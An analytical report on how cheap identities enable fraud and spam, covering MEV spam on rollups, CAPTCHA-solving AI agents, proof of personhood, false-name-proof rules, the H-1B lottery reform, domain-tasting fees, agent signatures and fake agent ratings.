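*Batching Trades on Automated Market Makers* (Canidio and Fritsch, 2023) shows that a pool that trades each batch at one price can eliminate sandwich attacks and arbitrageurs' profits if arbitrageurs compete. The paper's simulation with real market prices suggests that people who supply the pool's tokens would earn about as much as they did on Uniswap. Canidio and Fritsch both worked with CoW's developers. Their result concerns a new kind of pool, so it doesn't show how well CoW Swap's customers have done.

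Counting sandwich attacks wouldn't show that either. If few solvers compete for an order, the winner can give the customer a poor price without attacking anyone. A better test would compare the prices customers received with those available elsewhere at the same moment.

### How cheap transactions attract spam

Rollups made transactions cheap and hid pending orders, so arbitrage bots began sending transactions that check prices on many exchanges and trade only if they find a profit. Researchers call these transactions spam because most find nothing but still use the network's computing capacity, which is measured in units called gas.

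Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes a bot on Base that made about 350 failed attempts for each success. One success earned it $0.12. Including the failed attempts, each success used about 132 million gas, while a simple arbitrage needs only about 200,000.

Gas use on Base grew by 11 million gas a second in the four months after November 2024, and spam accounted for almost all of the increase. Flashbots says that spam used more than half the gas on several rollups but accounted for less than a tenth of the fees, though its detailed figures are 57 percent of gas and 9 percent of fees on OP Mainnet (usually called Optimism), and 56 and 14 percent on Base. Flashbots was developing an auction to replace this kind of searching for MEV, so it had an interest in presenting the problem as serious.

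Other estimates vary because they cover different periods and count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | Transactions that check at least four prices and move no tokens | February 2025 | Base 56% |
| Solmaz and colleagues | Everything sent to arbitrage bots' programs, including successful trades | January to March 2025 | Arbitrum 7%, Base 51%, Optimism 55% |
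| Category Labs | Everything sent to programs that often search and rarely trade | 2025 | About a quarter on Base and Arbitrum |
| Wu and Öz | Arbitrage bots' failed attempts | June 2025 to February 2026 | Base 21% |

The second row comes from *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025). The third comes from Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure*, which summarizes a longer paper, and the last from Wu and Öz's *To Wait or To Probe*.

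Estimates of spam's share of gas on Base differ mostly because they cover different periods. Spam peaked at more than half of gas in early 2025 and then declined, so estimates for longer or later periods are lower. Including successful trades changes the estimates little, since Wu and Öz found that these trades used only 1.3 percent of gas.

Definitions matter more on Arbitrum. Solmaz and colleagues identified bots by their successful arbitrages, which leaves out programs that never succeeded and those looking for loans to liquidate. Category Labs counts both, and its figure also covers the rest of 2025, when Arbitrum's spam was increasing.

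### What fees and capacity can do

The longer *Blockspace Under Pressure* paper, by Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), models how much spam bots will send. Suppose an opportunity worth $1 appears at a random point in a block that contains S spam transactions. The first spam transaction after that point captures it, so each earns $1/(S + 1) on average. Bots will add transactions until that average falls to the cost of sending one, so they will send 99 if each costs 1 cent and 49 if each costs 2 cents.

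Bots spend nearly $1 in either case, as in Tullock's raffle, but the higher fee halves the number of their transactions that the network has to process.

In the model, spam also takes a growing share of each addition to capacity. In the paper's numerical example, users get about 68 percent of an extra unit when capacity is 1,000 units, but only 29 percent as it approaches 1,330. Beyond that point, extra capacity goes unused. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum fee, and advise networks to stop adding capacity once users would get too little of the next unit. With a minimum share of 60 percent, the network in the example would stop at about 1,070 units.

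Base has tried both measures. In June 2025 it cut its target for gas use by 29 percent. Spam fell by 34 percent over the next 30 days, but other activity also fell, by 24 percent.

Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it in steps to 0.005 gwei per unit of gas. If ETH is worth $2,000, an ordinary trade that uses 200,000 gas pays a fifth of a cent. At that price, the bot that Flashbots described would pay about $1.32 in fees for each success, which earned it $0.12.

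Spam's share of gas on Base fell from 27 percent to about 10 percent by the end of February 2026, and mostly stayed below that from March to June. The share rose after two of the fee increases, perhaps because volatile prices created more opportunities. Arbitrum doubled its minimum fee in January 2026, and spam's share fell only from 21.5 to 20.0 percent over the next 90 days. A small fee increase may not reduce spam much when opportunities are valuable.

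Base also began dividing its two-second blocks into 200-millisecond parts in July 2025. The early parts had little room for large transactions, so hundreds of the bots that searched most widely left. The remaining bots sent smaller transactions more often, and the number of spam transactions hardly changed. Spam's share of gas fell, although Base's capacity cut a few weeks earlier may have contributed.

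Wang and colleagues expect encrypted mempools, which hide orders, to increase spam because bots that can't see an opportunity have more reason to guess. Flashbots proposes to let searchers read orders inside secure hardware that allows them to trade after a customer but not before. Users would have to trust the hardware.

### Selling priority

Arbitrum used to process transactions strictly by arrival time, which encouraged traders to spend money on speed. In April 2025 it introduced Timeboost, which auctions an express lane for each minute. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. The winner still can't see other people's pending orders, so this doesn't make sandwich attacks easy. Money that traders might have spent on faster connections goes to Arbitrum instead.

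*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) examined the first few months of Timeboost, Arbitrum's auction for express-lane access. Two companies won more than 90 percent of the auctions, and about 22 percent of express-lane transactions failed. Bidding weakened over time, so Arbitrum's revenue fell. Timeboost let Arbitrum capture some of the value of being first, but it didn't end spam or spread access widely.

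Ethereum's developers have proposed writing its block auction into the network's rules, under a plan called EIP-7732. A builder would commit to a payment before revealing its block, and the validator would get the money even if the builder failed to deliver. In 2025 the developers chose EIP-7732 as a main feature of the Glamsterdam upgrade, but Heimbach and colleagues still listed it among proposals in September 2026. It wouldn't hide customers' orders from builders or stop sandwich attacks.

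### The brothers who trapped the bots

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, got a relay to reveal a block's contents too early and took about $25 million from trading bots in 12 seconds. According to prosecutors, the scheme worked roughly as follows:

1. The brothers offered trades in obscure tokens as bait. Sandwich bots responded with bundles that bought the tokens first, planning to sell them after the brothers' purchases.
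2. Ethereum chose one of the brothers' validators to add a block, and a relay offered it a block containing those bundles.
3. The validator sent the relay a signed commitment with false entries. The relay had a software bug and revealed the block's contents, even though the network would reject the commitment.
4. The brothers replaced their purchases with sales. The bots spent their money on the tokens, and the brothers then sold their own, which left the bots with tokens they could hardly sell.

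The government charged the brothers with wire fraud and other crimes in 2024. The defense called the scheme a legitimate trading strategy. In November 2025 the jury couldn't agree and the judge declared a mistrial. The brothers asked for an acquittal, arguing that the evidence couldn't support a conviction.

Judge Jessica Clarke granted it on November 16, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, a false statement important enough to affect a decision. The false entries weren't material because they didn't affect what the relay did, as Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*.

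Clarke wrote that the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral," and that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct." The bots' owners had relied on software to enforce the order of trades, and violating that expectation was not in itself fraud.

The BOTS Act prohibits getting around a ticket seller's controls, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that a broker's lie influenced anybody. Prosecutors had no comparable rule for Ethereum, so they had to charge the scheme under a fraud law that requires deception. Clarke's ruling doesn't bind other judges. An appeals court is unlikely to review it, because the Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks.

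## Can identity checks or small charges stop one operator from posing as thousands?

Ticket brokers and airdrop farmers need many accounts that look like different customers, and websites have long used CAPTCHAs to keep software from opening them. CAPTCHAs were a weak barrier even before AI could solve them, because operators could pay people to do it. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues reported that solving services charged as little as $1 per thousand puzzles, so a CAPTCHA could add as little as a tenth of a cent to the cost of an account.

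### People and AI agents on CAPTCHAs

The first CAPTCHAs, in the early 2000s, showed distorted text. When software could read it, websites switched to grids of photographs, and later to small logic games such as rotating an object until it faces the right way.

Within about a year, AI agents could solve many of the newer puzzles. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* reported that people solved 93.3 percent of puzzles across 20 types and that every AI agent did far worse. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that by early 2026 leading models always passed a test that involved picking out an animal. They also passed "Bingo," in which the player swaps two cells to complete a line, 80 to 90 percent of the time.

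*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90 percent on plain web pages, 79 percent on cluttered pages and 62 percent on harder versions of some puzzles. Scores fell much further when the test also checked whether the clicks and drags formed a plausible path to the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored highest, at 45 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24 percent.

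*Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) also found that people and agents clicked in different patterns on two CAPTCHA formats, though they scored about equally. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in this result. Their other experiments suggest that the difference may not last. On three other tasks, software trained to spot agents mistook ordinary leading models for people at most 20 percent of the time, but it mistook a model trained on millions of human decisions for a person 44 percent of the time. Training a model to copy human behavior on one task made it even more convincing, though most of that advantage disappeared on other tasks. Websites that rely on behavior to detect agents may therefore have to keep changing their tests.

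Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle, on which people scored 98.8 percent and the best model 5.9 percent. They kept only types that another model failed more than 70 percent of the time, which partly explains the models' low scores. The models also date from late 2025, before anyone had a reason to train one on these puzzles. Even at 5.9 percent, an operator that can retry for free gets through after about 17 attempts on average. Retrying can still take a lot of time, since the slower models needed 16 to 77 minutes for a difficult puzzle.

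In June 2026 the security company DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 popular sites. Its *State of Bot & Agent Security Report* (2026) says that 65.3 percent of the sites stopped none of the bots and 2.4 percent stopped all ten. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, points out that DataDome sells bot protection and that nobody has audited its figures. The test also doesn't show how many sites would let a bot open an account, because a site may sensibly let anybody read its homepage and check visitors only when they log in or pay.

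Even a perfect CAPTCHA would show only that a person was present, so Elite Events' hired ticket buyers could have passed one every time they opened another account.

### The social cost of cheap names

Opening a new account also lets people escape a bad reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, analyzes this problem in a community where members deal with one another repeatedly and can see how each name has behaved, but anyone can return under a new name.

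Suppose a seller on an online marketplace can make an extra $30 by cheating a customer. If new accounts trade on the same terms as old ones, the seller can cheat, abandon the account and start again. The marketplace could instead make new sellers earn $10 less on each of their first four sales. Starting again would then cost $40, so cheating would no longer pay, but every honest newcomer would also lose $40.

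Friedman and Resnick showed that when names are free to replace, no arrangement does much better than treating newcomers worse at first in this way. Some distrust of strangers therefore comes with letting people change names easily. Vesting similarly makes every new account in an airdrop wait for its reward.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" also considers charging a fee for each name, but a fee high enough to deter cheats might exclude poor people. Its preferred solution is to give each person one free, permanent name per community. An authority would check that nobody got two, and cryptography would prevent the authority from learning which name belonged to whom. Proof of personhood uses essentially the same approach.

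### Rules that don't reward splitting

An institution could avoid identity checks if its rules gave people no reason to open extra accounts. Economists and computer scientists call a rule "false-name-proof" if nobody can gain by taking part under several names.

For a reward that depends on how much money someone deposits, the condition is simple. If f(x) is the reward for depositing x, splitting a deposit never helps as long as

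f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x + y)

If the reward is 5 percent of the deposit, an operator gains nothing by splitting money across accounts, because $1,000 earns $50 whether it sits in one account or ten. A flat gift of $20 per account rewards splitting, because ten accounts get $200. So does any rule that favors small depositors. If the reward is the square root of the deposit, $100 in one account earns $10, but the same money spread over 100 accounts earns $100.

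Rules that treat people equally or favor those with less most need an identity check, because one operator can gain by splitting its money across many accounts. A rule that pays in proportion to money removes that gain, but it gives most of the reward to the rich.

The problem is less obvious in auctions of several items. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, the items go to the combination of bidders that reports the highest total value, and each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Honest bidding is then the best strategy for anyone who uses only one name.

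Suppose Ann values a pair of adjoining seats at $100 and Bob values the pair at $80. Neither wants a single seat. If both bid honestly, Ann wins and pays $80. Now suppose Bob enters as two people, each bidding $90 for one of the seats. Together these bids total $180 and beat Ann's $100. If either false bidder had stayed away, Ann would have won, and the remaining bidders would have got $100 of value instead of $90, so each false bidder pays $10. Bob gets seats worth $80 to him for $20.

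*The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) proves that no auction of this general kind can both prevent bidders from gaining by using false names and always give the items to the people who value them most. The seller has to accept a worse allocation or check identities.

Voting is even harder to protect. If people can vote as often as they like under new names, a majority doesn't show what most people want. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), Vincent Conitzer worked out the best rule that such voters can't manipulate. With two options, that rule picks the unanimous choice if there is one and otherwise decides by coin toss, even if the vote is 999 to 1.

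### One chance per passport

The H-1B visa lottery shows what happens when a government switches from counting entries to counting people. H-1B visas let American employers hire foreign graduates for skilled jobs. Congress allows 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities, and the government holds a draw when employers want more.

Since 2020, employers have entered the draw by filing a short online registration instead of a full application. Several employers could register the same person, and each registration counted as a separate entry. Some workers had several real job offers, but companies could also work together to improve a person's chances. Registrations for people entered more than once rose by 147 percent in a year, according to SHRM, the professional association for human resources.

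In the draw held in 2023, each registration had roughly a 15 percent chance of being selected in the first round. Someone with five registrations had about a 55 percent chance of having at least one selected.

DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) changed the visa lottery to select people instead of registrations. Each person now gets one entry, however many employers register them. If the person is selected, all of those employers may apply for the visa. Employers must give the number of the passport the person will use to enter the country, and nobody can be registered under two passports. After commenters raised the problem of refugees and stateless people, DHS also allowed other travel documents.

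The first draw under the new rule was in 2024. The immigration agency, USCIS, published figures for that draw and the one before it:

| | 2023 draw | 2024 draw |
|---|---|---|
| **What gets an entry** | Each registration | Each person |
| **Eligible registrations** | 758,994 | 470,342 |
| **People registered** | About 446,000 | About 442,000 |
| **Registrations per person** | 1.70 | 1.06 |
| **Employers** | About 52,000 | About 52,700 |

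Registrations fell by 38 percent, while the number of people fell by only about 1 percent. A fall in demand for visas would have reduced both, so nearly all of the decline came from repeat registrations. USCIS partly credits its fraud investigations, and this comparison can't separate their effect from the rule's. But the rule removed the benefit of a repeat registration even for companies that didn't expect to be caught.

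It also raised the first-round chances of people with only one registration from about 15 percent to about 26 percent. DHS had proposed to stop related companies from registering the same person, but it postponed that restriction because such registrations should no longer improve anyone's chances.

Later draws are harder to interpret. Registrations fell to 343,981 in 2025, according to Gujarat Samachar's *US data shows 26.9% drop in H1-B visa registrations* (2026). But Visatrax's *H-1B Registration Numbers for FY 2026 H-1B Cap Reveal an Increase* reports that the number of people registered also fell by at least a fifth, to 336,153. By then, few repeat registrations were left to remove. EY suggests that employers registered fewer people because the fee had risen from $10 to $215. If so, the higher fee mostly deterred employers with one genuine candidate.

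In 2026 the government began to favor better-paid jobs in the draw, under a rule from DHS (2025). It had already introduced a $100,000 charge for petitions, as Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026) reports. Because of these two changes, figures from that draw provide little evidence about the effect of counting people. The DHS rule may also give employers a reason to exaggerate pay.

The passport check added little burden because winners already had to show a passport to get a visa. Winners also couldn't sell the visa to anyone else. Concert tickets have neither advantage unless the performer ties them to a name and checks it at the door.

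### Proving personhood without a name

Most websites would lose customers if they asked for a passport, and many people don't want websites to know who they are. A proof-of-personhood system tries to verify that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who that person is.

The best-known example is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's irises and turns their pattern into a code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person gets a credential on their phone. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows that its owner is enrolled and hasn't already used that credential for the same purpose. The proof is different for each website, so two sites can't compare records to find shared customers.

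Checking that someone is new gets harder as the system grows, because the software must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If two different people's codes match by mistake once in a billion comparisons, a system with 100 million people enrolled would wrongly turn away almost 10 percent of newcomers. To wrongly turn away only one in 10,000, the system would need a rate of mistaken matches about a thousand times lower.

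*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for such systems and proposes two requirements. An issuer should give each person no more than one credential, and nobody should be able to trace a person's activity across websites, even if the issuer and the websites work together. The issuer could be a government or a private organization, and could use existing documents instead of biometrics.

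They prefer several issuers, so that no single organization can decide who takes part in online life. A person might then get a credential from each. If a website accepted five issuers, one person could open five accounts, which is still much better for the website than thousands.

Privacy regulators have worried more about enrollment than about what websites see. Spain's data protection agency ordered the World project to stop collecting data there in March 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in 2025. The project had offered people cryptocurrency to enroll, which raises the question of whether poor people freely agreed to the iris scan. Someone whose iris code leaks also can't change their irises, although World says it doesn't need to keep the photographs.

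Any such system will exclude some people. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 800 million people have no official identity document. Others live far from an Orb, have an eye condition that prevents a scan or refuse to give biometrics to a private company. If more websites require a credential, people without one will be shut out of more of the web.

People who qualify can still sell their credentials. In 2023, news reports described a black market where verified World accounts sold for around $30. At that price, credentials for the roughly 1,300 accounts that the ticket broker REPS & Company allegedly used for one Beyoncé concert would have cost about $39,000, less than 5 percent of the alleged profit. The broker could also have used the same credentials for other concerts.

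The price of a credential would probably rise if many brokers were buying, and a sold credential is harder to use if a website asks for a new scan of the original owner's face at every purchase. But frequent scans annoy honest customers and reduce privacy, and a broker can pay the owner to be available for them. Proof of personhood limits an operator to one account for each person it can find who is willing to cooperate. That would make it much harder to farm an airdrop worth $5 per account, but it would do less to protect ticket sales for a concert where each account can make hundreds of dollars.

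### A 20-cent fee and the end of domain tasting

A charge can work without identifying every customer. In the 2000s, anyone who registered a web address could cancel within five days for a full refund. The grace period gave buyers time to correct a typing error, but speculators used it for "domain tasting." They registered huge numbers of addresses, saw how many visitors each attracted and canceled those that drew too few. CircleID's *ICANN Sets the Schedule to Kill Domain Tasting* says speculators returned 99.9 percent of the addresses.

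In June 2008 buyers canceled 17.7 million domain registrations within the grace period. More than 15.7 million of these were for .com addresses, over seven for every .com address that buyers kept.

ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses, then began charging for excess cancellations. It billed registrars, the companies that sell the addresses. Each could still cancel up to 10 percent of its net new registrations every month without charge, or 50 if that was more. ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* gives the totals:

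| Month | Charge per excess cancellation | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | None | 17,668,750 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | 2,785,605 |
| April 2009 | $6.75 or more at most registries | 58,218 |

Cancellations fell 84 percent within a month of the 20-cent fee. By the time the larger charge took effect, they were 99.7 percent below their original level. Two years later, ICANN's *Final Status Report to the GNSO Council on AGP Limits Policy Implementation* (2011) still cited the 99.7 percent figure as proof of success.

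The charge seems to have had little effect on genuine buyers. They registered and kept 2.12 million .com addresses in June 2008 and 2.08 million in April 2009, according to an ICANN (2009) message summarizing the results.

A tiny fee had such a large effect because tasters paid it hundreds of times for each address they kept. Suppose a registrar tastes a million addresses in a month, keeps 1,000 and can cancel 100 for free. At 20 cents for each of the other 998,900 cancellations, it pays about $200 for every address it keeps. At $6.75 per cancellation, it pays more than $6,700. A registrar that sells 1,000 addresses to ordinary customers and cancels 50 of them pays nothing.

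The .org registry had already tried a gentler version, charging 5 cents per cancellation when a registrar canceled more than 90 percent of its registrations. eWeek called this far too tolerant but argued that it would still work, because no taster could make money while keeping 11 percent of its addresses. In June 2008, before ICANN's fee began, .org had only 35,052 cancellations. .com had about 450 times as many, a bigger gap than the difference in the registries' sizes would explain.

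ICANN's free allowance could have given tasters a new reason to split into many registrars. A taster could have cancelled a million addresses without paying by using 20,000 registrars with 50 cancellations each. But a company has to apply to ICANN and sign a contract to become a registrar, so extra identities were expensive, and the fee worked partly because ICANN already knew whom to bill.

### Why postage didn't stop spam

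Spam looks like an even better target for a small charge. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues followed a campaign that sent about 350 million emails advertising a fake pharmacy and led to 28 attempted purchases, mostly of around $100. That is 12.5 million emails per attempted purchase, so a charge of a hundredth of a cent per email would have cost the spammer $1,250 for each one.

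But nobody had a practical way to collect the money. Email passes between millions of independently run computers, and no central body like ICANN existed to bill senders. Researchers therefore proposed requiring computing time instead. Before sending a message, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle that took a few seconds or minutes, and the recipient's computer could check the answer instantly.

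In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued against making email senders solve a computational puzzle for each message. Spammers sent much of their mail from other people's computers, which they had taken over with malware, so solving the puzzles would use somebody else's electricity. Some honest senders, such as mailing lists, also send a great deal of email. Laurie and Clayton concluded that any puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop a significant number of honest senders.

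Suppose a computer must spend five minutes solving a puzzle for each email it sends. One computer can send 288 emails a day. A spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers can send 2.9 million a day, but a charity with one computer needs more than 17 days to write to 5,000 supporters. Making the puzzle easier increases the charity's and the spammer's sending rates by the same factor.

Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006) that a mail service could give easy puzzles to senders with a good record and hard ones to strangers. This would help established mailing lists, but it would bring back Friedman and Resnick's problem, because a new charity would get the same hard puzzles as a new spammer.

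A small charge works mainly when abusers have to pay it far more often per success than ordinary users do. Domain tasters paid hundreds of times for each address they kept, while most customers never paid. Ticket brokers, however, pay no more often per ticket than fans do. If an account costs $5 and lets its owner buy four tickets, both pay $1.25 a ticket, which is trivial for a broker who makes $40 on each. A fee large enough to eliminate that profit would also add $40 to the price of a fan's ticket.

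For a charge to work, the attacker must also pay it with its own money. Spammers with hijacked computers could meet the demands of computational postage, which requires a computation for each email sent, at almost no expense to themselves. Stolen cards could likewise let an attacker charge a cash fee to someone else. A refundable deposit is easier on honest users than a fee, but only if the institution can reliably tell who deserves to get it back.

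### Who answers for an agent?

CAPTCHAs and proof of personhood are both meant to keep software out, which is a problem when a genuine customer sends an AI agent to buy something. A website could instead ask the agent to show which company is responsible for it.

Agents already send a name with each request, but the name is only text, so any bot can copy it. DataDome reports that false claims to be a known AI agent rose by 45 percent between February and July 2026.

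Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare began promoting in 2025, replaces the name with a digital signature. The agent's operator creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its own web domain. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Each signature covers the address of the site the agent is visiting and soon expires, so someone who intercepts it can't use it on another site or save it for later.

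Several large companies quickly adopted the method. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Amazon added signatures to a browser it provides for agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops recognize shopping agents, is based on the same method. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a group to standardize the method.

Websites seem to have been slower to check whether agents are genuine. In June 2026, DataDome tested sites' homepages with bots, some of which pretended to be known AI agents. At least 65.3 percent of sites failed to stop an impostor, since that share let every test bot through. Some sites may check signatures only at login or checkout, where it matters more. They have a growing reason to check at login, because AI agents and crawlers made 99.7 million requests to the login pages of DataDome's customers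 in June, up from 11.9 million in January.

A signature lets websites hold an operator accountable for its past behavior. If a company's agents keep breaking ticket limits, a seller can block them all, and the company can't evade the block by changing its IP addresses. But it could register a new domain for about $10 and publish another key. Websites will therefore be wary of unfamiliar domains, which protects them but favors companies like OpenAI and Amazon over new competitors. A service such as Cloudflare that checks signatures for many websites could also gain considerable influence over which agents can use the web.

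A ticket seller learns little about an individual customer from a large company's signature. If a broker opened 1,000 accounts with a popular shopping agent, the seller would see 1,000 requests with the same valid signature, just as it would from 1,000 fans. The agent's operator may be better placed to notice that all the accounts use one payment card, but it would lose a customer by reporting this. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use personhood credentials to vouch for their agents, which would let the seller enforce a limit per person without learning who the person is. The broker would then need 1,000 people willing to lend their credentials.

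## What changes when the bot is a capable AI agent?

Programmers built most older bots for one site or one kind of site, so a bot written to buy concert tickets can't collect airline miles. They also had to repair the bots whenever the site changed. A capable AI agent can read an unfamiliar page, work out which actions the rules reward and keep working after a redesign. In the profit formula n(pv − c) − F, this flexibility mainly lowers F, the setup cost.

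In the earlier example, each account made an average of $8, so an operator who spent $10,000 on setup needed 1,250 accounts to break even. If the setup costs $100, 13 accounts are enough.

### Small schemes become worth attacking

Suppose a local coffee chain gives new members a $20 credit and would end the offer after losing money on 200 fake accounts. At an average margin of $8 per account, an operator can make at most $1,600 before setup costs. Nobody would spend $10,000 on software to get that, but an operator who spends $100 makes $1,500. Many referral bonuses, free trials and paid surveys have probably been safe only because they were too small to justify a custom bot.

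A cheap setup doesn't make farming profitable when each account loses money. If the credit were $5 and 60 percent of accounts escaped detection, each account would bring in $3 on average and cost $4, so the offer would still be safe from farming. Agents may also make each account cheaper by replacing hired workers, but the account may still need a phone number or a payment card.

Cheaper setup also attracts more rivals. In Tullock's raffle model, each of n equal rivals expects a profit of V/n² before setup costs, where V is the value of the prize, so rivals keep joining until that profit equals the setup cost. For a $40,000 prize, two rivals enter if setup costs $10,000 each, and they spend a total of $20,000 on accounts. If setup costs $100, 20 rivals enter and spend a total of $38,000 on accounts. Setup and accounts together use up the whole prize in both cases, but at $4 per account, the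 institution faces 9,500 fake accounts with the cheaper setup instead of 5,000.

Lawsuits work poorly against small operators. The FTC has taken years to bring a handful of cases against large ticket brokers, and it can't sue thousands of people with 13 accounts each. A coffee chain can use AI to check sign-ups too, but it has to pay for that protection whether or not anyone attacks.

### Accounts that no longer look alike

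Investigators caught many airdrop farmers because their accounts did the same things in the same order. An operator can tell an agent to give each account its own schedule, writing style and pattern of purchases, which used to take extra programming but may now take one more sentence of instructions.

Small groups are also harder to spot than large ones. Suppose a site investigates whenever 50 accounts share an internet address. An operator with 13 accounts never reaches that number. If the site lowers the threshold to 10, it will also investigate student houses and small offices.

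Investigators can still check details that cost money to vary, such as payment cards, delivery addresses and the source of an account's funds. A more capable agent would still have to put money into each account, although it could route the money more carefully.

### How large is the agent economy?

The best public figures cover payments on blockchains. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that AI agents had made more than 140 million of these payments by early 2026. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a lower, adjusted figure for x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for data or computing power when it requests them. Circle's *Beyond Agentic Payments* covers a newer system, the Machine Payments Protocol.

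| What the figure covers | Payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents' blockchain payments to early 2026 | 140 million | $43 million | 31 cents |
| x402 since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Machine Payments Protocol to July 17, 2026 | 1.7 million | $240,000 | 14 cents |

These are small sums. The ticket broker REPS & Company allegedly spent 30 times the largest total on tickets. But the table leaves out purchases that shopping agents make with customers' ordinary cards, so it understates how much people already buy through agents.

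Transaction counts may also overstate genuine demand on blockchains. Circle cites a March 2026 estimate by the news site CoinDesk that x402 handled about $28,000 a day in real payments, much of it from testing and one team's product. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* (2026), an x402 payment in USDC looks the same on a blockchain as any other transfer authorized that way, so counting these transfers gives only an upper limit on x402 payments.

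Even a correctly identified payment may be fake, since an operator can pay itself to look popular. Investigators usually recognize fake activity because it is automated, regular and tiny, but *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce* (2026) points out that genuine agent payments have the same traits. It proposes checking whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a count of more than 550,000 AI agent identities registered on blockchains by October 2026. The number of working agents could be much smaller, because one person can register thousands of identities.

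### A good rating for half a cent

Since January 2026, a proposed standard called ERC-8004 has let agents on Ethereum register an identity and rate one another. The *AgentValve* paper summarizes a study by Xiong and colleagues of these ratings on three blockchains. More than 98 percent of the ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. For the typical rated agent, one top rating was enough to raise its score above 90, the study's threshold for trust. Submitting that rating cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

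Between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, got their first funds from the same source as other reviewers, so they may have belonged to coordinated campaigns. A shared source isn't proof, since a company might fund its customers' wallets. Without those reviewers, 87 percent of the rated agents on the Base network would have no ratings left.

Honest ratings wouldn't fully solve the problem if a dishonest agent's operator could start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an operator who can either keep serving customers or take the money they have entrusted to the agent and start over. A better reputation gives the operator more to lose, but it also attracts more money to steal.

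Suppose an agent handles $1,000 at a time and earns its operator $100 a month. If the operator steals the $1,000 and needs four months to rebuild the business, the theft costs $400 in lost income and leaves a gain of $600. Honesty would pay better if rebuilding took more than ten months. Even with a four-month rebuild, a $700 deposit that the operator forfeits for cheating would make theft unprofitable, but honest operators would have to tie up $700 too. Gatta and colleagues warn that such deposits can make honest operation more expensive.

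*AgentValve* is designed to limit the damage from fake identities without detecting them. Each agent sets a dollar limit on how far it trusts each other agent, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller. Suppose honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts. The fraudster can open 10,000 more accounts that all vouch for one another, but honest buyers still can't have more than $20 at risk with them at once. If a buyer leaves a bad review, it permanently uses up the trust that backed the buyer's payment.

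Zhang and colleagues confirmed the limit in tests with up to 10,000 simulated fake identities. But approving a common payment cost 4 to 21 cents, or 13 to 68 percent of a 31-cent purchase. A new seller that nobody trusts yet must also pay for its first connection, so honest newcomers again bear part of the cost of identities being cheap to create.

### What happens in simulated markets

Researchers have also put language models into artificial markets to test situations that hardly exist yet. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five firms sell an identical product for a simulated year. The same AI model ran every firm in a given market. Customers compared a few firms' prices and bought from the cheapest.

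When each customer compared three firms, 87 percent of the firms run by Google's Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 percent of the firms run by OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged more than three times what the product cost them. No firm run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. The result for each model comes from three runs, with 15 firms in total.

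The researchers then told some of the firms never to sell below cost. When customers compared three prices, the Gemini market became stable only if all five firms had this instruction. When customers compared all five prices, more than 65 percent of firms failed under every model even if all of them had the instruction, presumably because firms with higher prices sold too little to cover their overheads.

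In this market, easier comparison shopping caused more failures. But the products were identical and no new firms could enter, so a real market might recover much better. Karten and colleagues also cite studies that found the opposite danger, where pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without explicit agreement.

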